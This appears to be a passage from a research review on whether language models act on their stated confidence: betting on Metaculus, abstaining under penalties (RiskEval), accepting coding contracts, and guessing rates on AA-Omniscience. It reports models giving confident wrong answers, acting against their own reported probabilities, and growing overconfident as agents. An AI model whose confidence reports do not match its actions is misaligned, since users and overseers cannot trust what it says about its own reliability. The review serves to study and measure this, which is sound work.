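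GPT-4o bet perfectly on a fair coin, whose price contains no information about how it will land, but often bet against its own forecasts on Metaculus. This suggests that it had less trouble turning a probability into a bet than keeping the same probability when it forecast and when it bet. A researcher could test this by recording the model's confidence before it sees the price, its confidence afterwards, and its bet. If the bet fits the second confidence, the model is acting on what it believes when it bets.

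Other features of the experiment could also have produced mismatches:

- **The worked example.** The betting prompt imagines a probability ten points above the market price and recommends $18.30 on "Yes". A model that imitated it would lean towards "Yes" whatever it believed.
- **Close calls.** Suppose a model's confidence is 46% and the price is 45.4%. The best logarithmic bet is about $1 on "Yes", but a bet on "No" counts as a full mismatch in direction.
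- **Unstable reports.** A model that states 50% one time and 40% the next is on both sides of a 45% price before it has placed any bet.

Pal and colleagues point out that the direction of the models' bets under linear utility had a correlation of around 90% with their direction under logarithmic utility, and conclude that the models' actions were consistent with one another. The bets are therefore unlikely to have been purely random, but a habit of betting on "Yes", or on whichever side the crowd favors, would also produce this agreement.

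The results are good evidence that the confidence these models report without seeing the price is a poor guide to the bets they make after seeing it. They are weaker evidence that the models bet against what they believed at the time. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the 79% ceiling may not apply to newer ones.

### Looking up answers and standing by them

Pal and colleagues' other two experiments don't involve a price. In the first, models answered 400 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they received the same questions, a search tool described as reliable, and an instruction to use it only when unsure.

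Because "unsure" has no exact threshold, Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten equal groups by confidence and checked whether models searched less often as their confidence rose. They scored this with a rank correlation, where +1 means that searching falls steadily as confidence rises and 0 means no relationship. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token-probability confidence had almost no relationship with searching.

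This method requires no assumptions about a model's preferences, but it can penalize a model that uses a strict confidence cutoff. Suppose a model always searches when its confidence is in the bottom half and never otherwise. Its behavior is perfectly consistent, but it scores only 0.87 because the correlation treats groups with identical search rates as ties. If it searches only in the bottom tenth, the score falls to 0.52. A model that searches rarely but sensibly could therefore get a moderate score.

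In the user-challenge experiment, the model answered a question and the user replied that the answer was wrong. A consistent model should stand by its answer more often when its confidence is high. Pal and colleagues used four sets of questions, covering code, short facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. They measured confidence from token probabilities and, for the three open models, also by sampling 100 answers. The average scores were:

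| Model | Token probabilities | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The GPT models did well here, although they had been among the least consistent bettors. Llama looks inconsistent when its confidence is measured from token probabilities, but fairly consistent when it is measured by sampling. The gap was very large on the short factual questions, where the scores were −0.89 from token probabilities and 0.64 from sampling. Llama's behavior towards the user was the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how Pal and colleagues measured its confidence.

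They also changed the instructions to the three open models. Asking a model to end its answer with a percentage confidence raised the sampling score by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.12 for telling it directly to stick to beliefs it was confident in. A model that has just written "95%" may defend its answer more consistently because the number is in the conversation. If so, asking for confidence changes the behavior that the stated confidence is meant to predict.

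Across all three experiments, the correlation between task performance and consistency averaged 0.51, compared with 0.17 for calibration. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the correlations with calibration did. For the betting experiment, Pal and colleagues measured calibration on a different set of 127 questions because they needed questions with known outcomes.

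Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between a model's measured confidence and its actions, and they think both are partly true. The methods of measuring confidence may miss whatever the model relies on when it acts, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. The disagreement between the two measures of Llama's confidence fits either explanation.

### Stakes in a fictional currency

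The size of a model's bets can indicate its confidence even if nobody asks it for a probability. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had six models answer 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three other models then predicted whether each answer would be right. In one condition, they started with a million units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and also bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.

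Larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. But Todasco didn't ask the models for a separate probability, so the experiment links stakes to accuracy, not to stated confidence. A model that staked 50,000 on a prediction might have called it 70% likely or 99% likely if asked.

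The stakes can't easily be turned into probabilities either. Each round had 150 bets, and the total staked could not exceed the model's balance. A model trying to maximize its expected balance in the first round would put about 100,000 on each of its ten surest predictions and 1 on each of the rest, so it might stake only 1 on a prediction it was 95% confident in. In one run, Qwen 3 Max staked 1 on every prediction in the first round, which looks more like caution about the game than doubt about all 150 predictions.

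Large bets may also have been more accurate partly because they came later. The models learned the results after each round, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth. Their average balance grew from 1 million to 4.3 million by the start of the fourth round, so they could bet more. Comparing large and small bets within each round would remove this problem.

### Bets that don't express the model's own opinion

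Newer models have placed bets over much longer periods. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet throughout a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. The models had to build statistical forecasts from past results and maximize the long-run growth rate of their money, which is the goal of the Kelly criterion. All five lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5.

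Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many did not then use it. In nine of the 25 runs, the model used no principled rule for the size of its bets. In seven, it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it when betting. In one of these seven, Kimi wrote a correct formula but kept making formatting errors when it tried to place bets, and it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. Anyone who inferred a probability from that bet would conclude that Kimi was almost certain of the result.

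Some bets went against the model's opinion because of its instructions. Since models might remember the real results, the prompt told them to follow a rule-based strategy and threatened to ban them from betting if they didn't. GPT-5.4 noted in its reasoning that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but followed its statistical forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 thought its forecast for a Burnley match was implausible, but followed it because it had adopted that method. The odds implied by these bets reflect the statistical forecasts rather than the models' beliefs, so they don't show that the models were inconsistent.

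Profits can't show whether a model's bets match its beliefs, because they also depend on the staking rule. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied several staking rules to the same archive of forecasts. Staking $10 on every apparent bargain lost 10.7%, while staking in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%. The paper's own system, which filtered out doubtful trades and used a quarter of the Kelly stake, gained 15.9%. The archive had only 59 decisions, so the ranking of the rules may not hold in a larger sample.

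Two larger trading benchmarks have related limits. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026), six models each received $10,000 to trade on the prediction market Kalshi and lost between 16% and 31% in 57 days. The benchmark scored models by account value and did not compare their trades with their stated probabilities. In *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026), software set each stake by multiplying a fixed amount by the model's stated confidence, so the stakes match the reports automatically and provide no independent evidence of what the model believes.

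### Choosing a gamble and putting a price on it

Even when the probabilities are known, the bet a model seems to prefer can depend on how the researcher asks. Psychologists have known of a similar effect in people since the 1970s. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces it to experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which David Grether and Charles Plott later made famous among economists. People consider two gambles, one with a high chance of a moderate prize, such as an 80% chance of $10, and one with a low chance of a large prize, such as a 20% chance of $40. They often choose the first but put a higher price on the second, which is called a preference reversal.

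An experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 found the same pattern. For each of 28 pairs of gambles, the models chose between the two gambles in one conversation and gave a selling price for each in two others. The choice and the prices ranked the gambles differently 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% of the time at the highest.

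The 48.4% disagreement rate is close to the 50% expected from random answers, but random disagreements would be split evenly between the two directions. Instead, the model chose the safer gamble and put a higher price on the riskier one in 38.9% of cases, and did the reverse in only 9.5%. The models also rarely went wrong when one gamble was plainly better, so they weren't simply failing to compare gambles.

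Noise also can't explain a difference in overall rates. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 30% of the time. At least 50% of its answers must then conflict, no matter how they are paired. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. More reasoning therefore removed much of the noise but less of the systematic reversal.

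If models treat bets on uncertain events in the same way, a researcher could infer two different probabilities for one event. Suppose a ticket pays $40 if a startup succeeds. If a risk-neutral model chooses an 80% chance of $10 over the ticket, its probability of success must be below 20%. But if it gives a selling price of $12 for the ticket, that implies a probability of 30%. Risk aversion alone can't reconcile the two answers, because it would also lower the selling price.

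For people, the reversal disappears when they value gambles in probabilities instead of money. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), participants gave each gamble a probability equivalent, the chance of winning a fixed prize that they would find equally attractive. They then valued the safer gamble more highly on average, in line with their choices. The spinner method described earlier also asks for a matching chance, so it may be a better way to infer a model's probabilities than asking it to price tickets. Smolin and Wilder found that framing a decision as a bet has an effect of its own, which is another reason to use more than one method.

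### Letting a model say that it has no preference

A forced choice makes a slight preference look the same as a strong one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the gap between the values that 24 language models endorse and the values they act on. They asked the models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They used each set of answers to rank 16 values, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

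This experiment is about values, not probabilities, but the answer format had a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between its rankings from the two parts was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Neutral answers didn't count towards the ranking, so the ranking reflected only the model's firmer preferences.

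Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too had the opposite effect, and many models' correlations fell to around zero or below. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. A researcher could report that a model's actions fit its values well or hardly at all, depending on where the researcher allows neutral answers.

The betting experiment on Metaculus also forced a choice, since every model had to bet on every question. With logarithmic utility, a model whose estimate was close to the price could show this by betting only $1. But the count of matching directions gives a $1 bet the same weight as a $100 bet, so near-indifference counts as much as a firm opinion.

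## Experiments in which models may decline to answer or act

The models in the Metaculus experiment had to bet on every question, even when they had no apparent reason to take either side. If a model may decline, researchers can increase the penalty for a mistake, which raises the decision threshold, and check whether the model becomes more cautious when it should.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

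Wang and colleagues built a test of this kind, called RiskEval. They gave ten models questions under the quiz scoring rule described earlier. Each prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence in the same reply. The prompts did not mention a threshold, because the researchers wanted to see whether the models would adjust by themselves.

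The questions came from three benchmarks of very different difficulty: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many disciplines), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models included small commercial ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, and open ones, such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the one given by the threshold formula for the model's stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match. Regret is the number of points a model loses on average when it departs from the formula, assuming its stated confidence is accurate.

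Suppose a model is 90% confident and the penalty is 10. The threshold is 10/11, or 90.9%, so the model should abstain. If it answers, its expected score is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points.

Abstaining scores 0, so the regret is 0.1 points. To compare different penalties, the researchers divide regret by 1 plus the penalty. Here that gives 0.1/11, or about 0.009, which is the gap between the model's 90% confidence and the 90.9% threshold for answering. Normalized regret always equals the gap between confidence and threshold when the decision is wrong, and 0 when it is right.

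The models were barely more likely to abstain as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also barely changed, as it should, since a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, with scores divided by 1 plus the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score with own choices | Score with the threshold rule |
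|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The last column shows the score if the threshold formula, applied to the model's stated confidence, had replaced the model's own decisions.

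Policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and fell abruptly at penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into unstable behavior, but a model that never changed its behavior could produce the same pattern. A model that always reports 90% confidence and always answers is perfectly consistent until the penalty reaches 9 and perfectly inconsistent after that. Half of the models had an average confidence between 84% and 91%, so one would expect a sharp drop around a penalty of 9.

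### Near misses and large ones

When the threshold is high, slight rounding can determine whether a choice counts as consistent. At a penalty of 100, the threshold is 99.01%. A model that is 99.5% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.995 − 0.5, or about half a point. But if it rounds its report to 99%, the report falls below the threshold and the answer counts as a failure. A model that reports whole percentages can answer consistently at this penalty only if it reports 100%.

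Policy consistency gives this failure the same weight as answering with a stated confidence of 30%. Normalized regret is more informative because it distinguishes the two, at 0.0001 for this failure and 0.69 for answering at 30%.

Consistency and regret can rank models in opposite orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash was consistent four times as often as GPT-4.1-mini but had twice the regret. Dividing regret by the share of inconsistent decisions gives the average size of a miss, which was about 7 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini, 31 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 46 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-4.1-mini may be using "90%" loosely to mean that it is very sure, but loose wording could not explain misses as large as GPT-5-nano's.

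### Does the threshold rule show that the confidence is useful?

Wang and colleagues take the better scores under the threshold rule as a sign that models have useful confidence estimates but fail to act on them. The results on Humanity's Last Exam support this only weakly. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0, which is higher than the score of any of the ten models even after the correction. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from answering less often, whatever the reason for abstaining.

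The results on easier questions are more convincing. On GSM8K, at penalties of 10 and above, the rule raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 0.019 to 0.030. Since both scores are above 0, the model's stated confidence must have helped separate the questions worth answering from the rest.

GPT-5-nano is an exception. Its average stated confidence on GSM8K was 81%, but its calibration error implies that it was right about 97% of the time. At high penalties, only 2% of its decisions matched its stated confidence, because it answered when that confidence favored declining. Yet making its decisions follow its stated confidence lowered its score slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002.

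### Could the choices follow a different confidence?

Wang and colleagues concede that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. GPT-5-nano's results on GSM8K are compatible with this, since a model with an internal probability of 97% would have been right to answer at many of these penalties.

This explanation does not work well for Humanity's Last Exam. The threshold is 9.1% at a penalty of 0.1 and 99.0% at a penalty of 100. A risk-neutral model would make the same choices at both extremes only if almost none of its answers had an internal probability between those two figures. GPT-4.1-mini answered most questions at high penalties, although its calibration error implies that it was right on only about 7% of them. To justify its choices, it would have needed to be more than 99% sure of nearly all its answers while reporting an average confidence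 of 91%. It seems more likely that it wasn't weighing the points at all. Risk aversion doesn't explain its choices either, because a risk-averse model would abstain more often than a risk-neutral one.

The prompt may partly explain this result, because it told the model to provide its best answer, which sounds like an instruction to answer. But behavior barely changed when Wang and colleagues used a second version that told models to use their confidence when deciding and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. Difficulty with arithmetic is also a poor explanation, because a model doesn't need to calculate 10/11 to be more cautious when the penalty is 100 than when it is 0.1.

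Smets's theory could justify answering when stated confidence is somewhat below the threshold, if that confidence is a belief in his sense and not a betting probability. This interpretation comes from outside the study, and the form of the question counts against it. Suppose a model has a 51% belief that its answer is right and no belief that it is wrong. Splitting the uncommitted 49% equally gives a betting probability of 75.5%, far below the 90.9% threshold for a penalty of 10. A belief of 91% would give a betting probability of 95.5%, enough for a penalty of 10 but not for a penalty of 100. The distinction between belief and betting probability could therefore justify some of the near misses, but not GPT-5-nano's average gap of 46 points.

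### Accepting or declining a task

Before a model working as an agent has an answer to judge, it has to decide whether to attempt the whole task. Barkan and colleagues tested this kind of decision by offering models coding contracts, with $1 to win or lose on each.

The models received nine contracts in a row, with all their earlier decisions and results still in their context. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each task had a 50% chance of being solvable, so accepting every contract and declining every contract both had an expected profit of zero. The experiment used 512 sequences, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

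Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success. After eight contracts, the models on average still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only slightly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose.

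Barkan and colleagues tested in two steps whether the models' choices were reasonable given their own overoptimistic estimates. They first grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, from −$8 to +$8, and found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all the decisions.

They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. If a model is indifferent between accepting and declining when its confidence is p, then

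p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is its current wealth and u is utility. Suppose a model with no money accepts only above 75%. If gaining a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility, losing a dollar must cost 3 units. Every model turned out to be risk averse, and every utility function increased with wealth, as it should for a rational agent trying to make a profit.

The second check is weaker than it looks. The equation can be rearranged to

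u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

As long as the thresholds are between 0 and 100%, each step in the utility function has the same sign as the one before. Setting the first dollar's value at 1 makes every step positive, so the function has to increase whatever the model does.

The first check could have failed, but some models may have passed it easily. If a model accepts 95% of the contracts in a group, a threshold below all its estimates will sort at least 95% of them correctly, even if its confidence has no influence on its choices. The reported average also gives each level of wealth equal weight, though some levels contain very few contracts. For example, a model can have $8 before the ninth contract only if it has succeeded at all eight earlier ones, which is possible in two of the 512 sequences.

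Claude Sonnet 3.5 is better evidence because it accepted about half of its contracts, so a threshold that accepts everything couldn't produce a high score. Its choices seem to have followed its stated confidence, but it wrote the estimate and then the decision in one line, so it could have fitted the decision to the estimate. Asking for the two in separate conversations would make the experiment more demanding.

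Sonnet's large drop in acceptance could have come from a small drop in confidence. If many of its estimates were just above the threshold for accepting a contract, lowering them by a few points would turn many acceptances into refusals. Alternatively, its failures may have made it more cautious without a matching change in its reported probabilities. The prompt included an instruction to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could compare the first contract with later ones that Sonnet considered when its balance was also zero. If Sonnet's threshold was higher for the later ones, experience changed its choices beyond the effect of any change in its reported confidence.

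### Why the two experiments disagree

Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices fitted their stated confidence, while Wang and colleagues found that they often didn't. Both studies asked for the confidence and the decision in one reply, so asking for them together can't explain the difference.

The findings differ partly because Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's confidence threshold from its choices, while Wang and colleagues calculated it from the penalty. A model that accepts an even-stakes contract only when its confidence is above 75% appears consistent and risk-averse under the first method, but is inconsistent under the second whenever it declines with a confidence between 50% and 75%.

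The other difference is that the contracts always had the same stakes. A model that accepts whenever its confidence is above 75%, regardless of the penalty for failure, would look rational in the contract experiment but fail RiskEval at high penalties. The contract experiment shows that stated confidence can predict which tasks a model accepts, but not that the model would become more selective if a failure cost $10. RiskEval suggests that many models wouldn't.

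Barkan and colleagues also studied confidence during longer tasks, in which models tried to fix problems in real software using up to 70 tool calls. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. Its confidence rose quickly on tasks it went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks it went on to fail. The models had no incentive to give up early, so these estimates can't be compared with a choice to stop or continue. An agent that used them to decide when to stop would probably keep going for too long.

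### Guessing rates on current models

The models in these two experiments are no longer among the strongest. More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The test's main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining, so a model trying to maximize it should answer when it is more than 50% confident.

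Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. On the version of the test introduced in October 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

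Other models guess much more. The page doesn't list Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 among the models with the lowest rates, but its accuracy of 68% and main score of 46 imply that about 22% of its answers were wrong and about 10% were partial or withheld. Its guessing rate was therefore 22/32, or roughly 70%. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a main score of 54, gives about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% partial or withheld. Fable answered more questions correctly, but Carbon scored higher because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

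The rate can also change a lot from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the earlier version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The October version has different questions, so the September rates aren't directly comparable with the ones above.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it doesn't show how either model behaves when it is unsure.

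A guessing rate measures a model's choices but not its stated confidence. In the earlier table of hypothetical models, B and C both answer all 100 questions and get 40 wrong, so both have a guessing rate of 100%. The rate doesn't distinguish B, which ignores its own estimates, from C, which acts on inflated ones.

The guessing rate can count wrong answers that were reasonable to give, although Artificial Analysis describes it as measuring how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% sure of its answers to 50 questions and 20% sure of its answers to another 50. It should answer the first 50 and decline the rest, which gives 40 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 50 refusals. Its guessing rate is 10/60, or 17%, although it made no error of judgment. A model could reduce the rate to zero by refusing every question.

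A model can also raise its rate by learning more. If it gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 67%, although it still makes the same 20 mistakes. This could explain some of the difference between Fable and Carbon, but not all of it, because Fable also gave more wrong answers in total.

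Researchers could compare a model's stated confidence with its decisions to answer or decline, using the subset of questions that Artificial Analysis (2025) published when it launched the test. They could ask the model for its confidence in one conversation and let it answer or decline in another. The prompt would have to include the scoring rule, since otherwise there is no confidence threshold for judging the model's decision.

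### Why models might learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace models' factual errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage.

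Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but the usual way of grading answers discourages it. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and don't penalize mistakes, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that honestly declines. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore tend to end up with models that guess.

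Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing mistakes. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the tests that matter most to developers still reward guessing.

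This account fits the RiskEval results well. A model that has learned from tests without penalties would answer nearly everything, and it might keep doing so when a prompt introduces a penalty. Kalai and colleagues support the account with a theoretical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but it remains unproven because they don't train the same model under different grading rules. GPT-6 Astra's lower guessing rate shows that the tendency to guess can change, but Artificial Analysis doesn't report what changed in its training.

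At least one prominent ranking now gives some weight to declining. The version of the overall Intelligence Index released in October gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Suppose the second component is 100% minus the guessing rate, and a model gets 60% of the questions right, gets 20% wrong and declines the other 20%. One extra guess then raises its index score only if the guess is more than about 77% likely to be right. This threshold depends on the model's current results, so no fixed rule for answering is best for every model.

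### Putting the confidence target in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that the prompt state the confidence target mentioned earlier and the matching penalty for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT similarly penalized wrong answers and explained the penalty in the instructions.

When a test doesn't state its target, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the target lets the same model do well at every level by adjusting its choices. Kalai and colleagues propose building these targets into established benchmarks, such as tests of software repair, instead of creating more specialized tests.

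The desired result is called behavioral calibration. A researcher checks it by asking the same questions with several confidence targets and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is right at each one. The model doesn't have to state a probability, which avoids unnatural sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain" of a birthday.

Behavioral calibration compares a model's choices with its accuracy, so it differs from both ordinary calibration and belief-action consistency. A model could decline exactly when it should and still say "95%" every time someone asked for its confidence, in which case a user could trust its choices but learn nothing about them from its reports. To detect this, a researcher would also need to collect stated confidence.

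Stating the threshold in the prompt would also help explain the failures in RiskEval, where Wang and colleagues gave models a penalty and left them to infer the threshold. If the same models behaved well when the prompt also said "answer only above 90.9%", their difficulty would be working out the threshold from the penalty. If they still answered everything, they would be failing to act on their own confidence even when told the threshold.

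### Training the report or the choice

Developers can also reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Mehul Damani and colleagues, is about training models to reason about their uncertainty. Whether such training also changes a model's choices depends on the reward for declining to answer or act.

Suppose the reward is 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model reports x, its expected reward is

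p − p(1 − p) − (x − p)² = p² − (x − p)².

This reward encourages honest reports but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. As with the earlier rewards, the model does best by reporting x = p, and its expected score is then p². This is positive whenever p is, so if declining scores 0, the model should answer any question it has some chance of getting right. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, for example, scores 0.01 points on average.

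Removing the point for a right answer has the opposite effect. An honest model then expects −p(1 − p) points for answering, so it does best to decline every question unless it is completely certain. A betting game with a logarithmic score has the same problem, since an honest report again has a negative expected score. All these rewards favor honest reports, but they lead to very different choices about when to answer.

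A developer who wants both can give the model points for declining. With the first reward, if declining earns t² points, the model should answer only when p² is greater than t², that is, when p is greater than t. A 90% threshold would require 0.81 points for declining. The reinforcement learning method for explicit confidence targets mentioned earlier directly trains the decision to answer or abstain. This can improve the model's choices, but it doesn't guarantee what the model will say when a user asks how confident it is.

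Training only a model's confidence reports could make them less consistent with its actions. A model that reports 90% confidence and answers every question, but is right only 10% of the time, has a normalized regret of 0.009 at a penalty of 10. If training lowers its reported confidence to 10% but it continues to answer, its regret rises to 0.81. The results on Humanity's Last Exam show a milder version of this contrast. GPT-5-nano was better calibrated than GPT-4.1-mini, with an average calibration error of 0.48 against 0.84, but its regret was six times as high because it kept answering after reporting low confidence.

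A developer could measure the effect by running RiskEval on the model before and after training. If training changed only the model's reports, the model will not abstain more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises. That model would suit the hospital software described earlier, but it would be no safer than before as an agent that makes the decision itself.

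## A consistency test that does not assume what the model wants

RiskEval judged models against a threshold calculated from the penalty, which is fair only if the model wants the points. Yamin and colleagues drop this assumption and ask whether any preferences could reconcile a model's reported probabilities with its choices. Some set of preferences can explain almost any single choice, but over many cases with known outcomes, some patterns can't come from any agent that is even roughly pursuing a goal.

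### Agents that roughly maximize something

Let θ be a patient's true condition (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and p the agent's probability that the patient is ill. The agent attaches a utility u(a, θ) to each action a in each condition, and the observer doesn't know these utilities. The expected utility of an action is

v_a(p) = (1 − p) × u(a, 0) + p × u(a, 1).

A perfect maximizer would always take the action with the highest value. Yamin and colleagues allow for noise by letting the agent choose the probability q_a of each action so as to maximize

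Σ q_a v_a(p) − C(q),

where C is any strictly convex function of the choice probabilities. Economists call this a perturbed utility maximizer. One version of C makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to its expected utility. If a right diagnosis is worth 4 and a wrong one 0, an agent with p = 30% values "ill" at 1.2 and "healthy" at 2.8, and diagnoses illness about 17% of the time. At p = 70% it does so 83% of the time. Another version of C pulls the agent towards a default way of behaving, as some training methods do with language models.

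The test allows utility to depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise the observer could explain every choice by supposing that the agent likes diagnosing some patients and not others. This restriction excludes some reasonable agents, such as a doctor who diagnoses older patients more readily because a missed illness would harm them more.

### Information missing from the report

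The first condition is sufficiency. Once an observer knows the reported probability, the agent's action should add no information about the outcome:

Pr(θ = 1 | p, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | p) for every action a.

This follows from the definition of the agent. The evidence about a patient affects the agent's action only through p, so its choices for patients with the same p differ only by chance.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and then diagnoses the same patients in separate conversations:

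| Model's diagnosis | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Healthy | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But if 30% reflected all the information the model used, about 12 of the 40 patients it diagnosed as ill would be ill, not 20. The model must have used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its reports. Caution can't explain this, because it might lead an agent to diagnose more patients as ill but wouldn't help it pick out the ones who are.

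Risk aversion can't explain a failure of sufficiency either. Yamin and colleagues show that sufficiency also holds for agents that follow prospect theory, a psychological account in which people give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities. Such an agent may act strangely given its belief, but that belief is still the only information it uses.

A model that reports random numbers and diagnoses by tossing a coin would satisfy sufficiency, so Yamin and colleagues also require the report to guide the action.

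### Choices that follow the report

The second condition is monotonicity. With only two possible diagnoses, how often a model diagnoses illness should not fall as its reported probability of illness rises. The option to defer complicates this because a model might defer most often when its reported probability is in the middle of the range.

To handle more than two actions, let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much more an action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then for any two probabilities p < p′, the condition is

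Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a,

with strict inequality whenever the choice probabilities differ.

The proof is short. At p the agent prefers its choice probabilities q to the alternative q′, and at p′ it prefers q′ to q. Adding the two inequalities cancels C and leaves

(p′ − p) × (Σ q′_a d_a − Σ q_a d_a) ≥ 0.

Since p′ is larger than p, the second bracket can't be negative.

The observer doesn't know the values of d, so the test searches for values that would make the inequality hold throughout. They are needed only up to scale, so the lowest can be 0 and the highest 1. In this invented example, d is 1 for "ill", 0.5 for deferring and 0 for "healthy":

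| Reported probability | "Ill" | Defer | "Healthy" | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.175 |
| Medium | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.45 |
| High | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0.775 |

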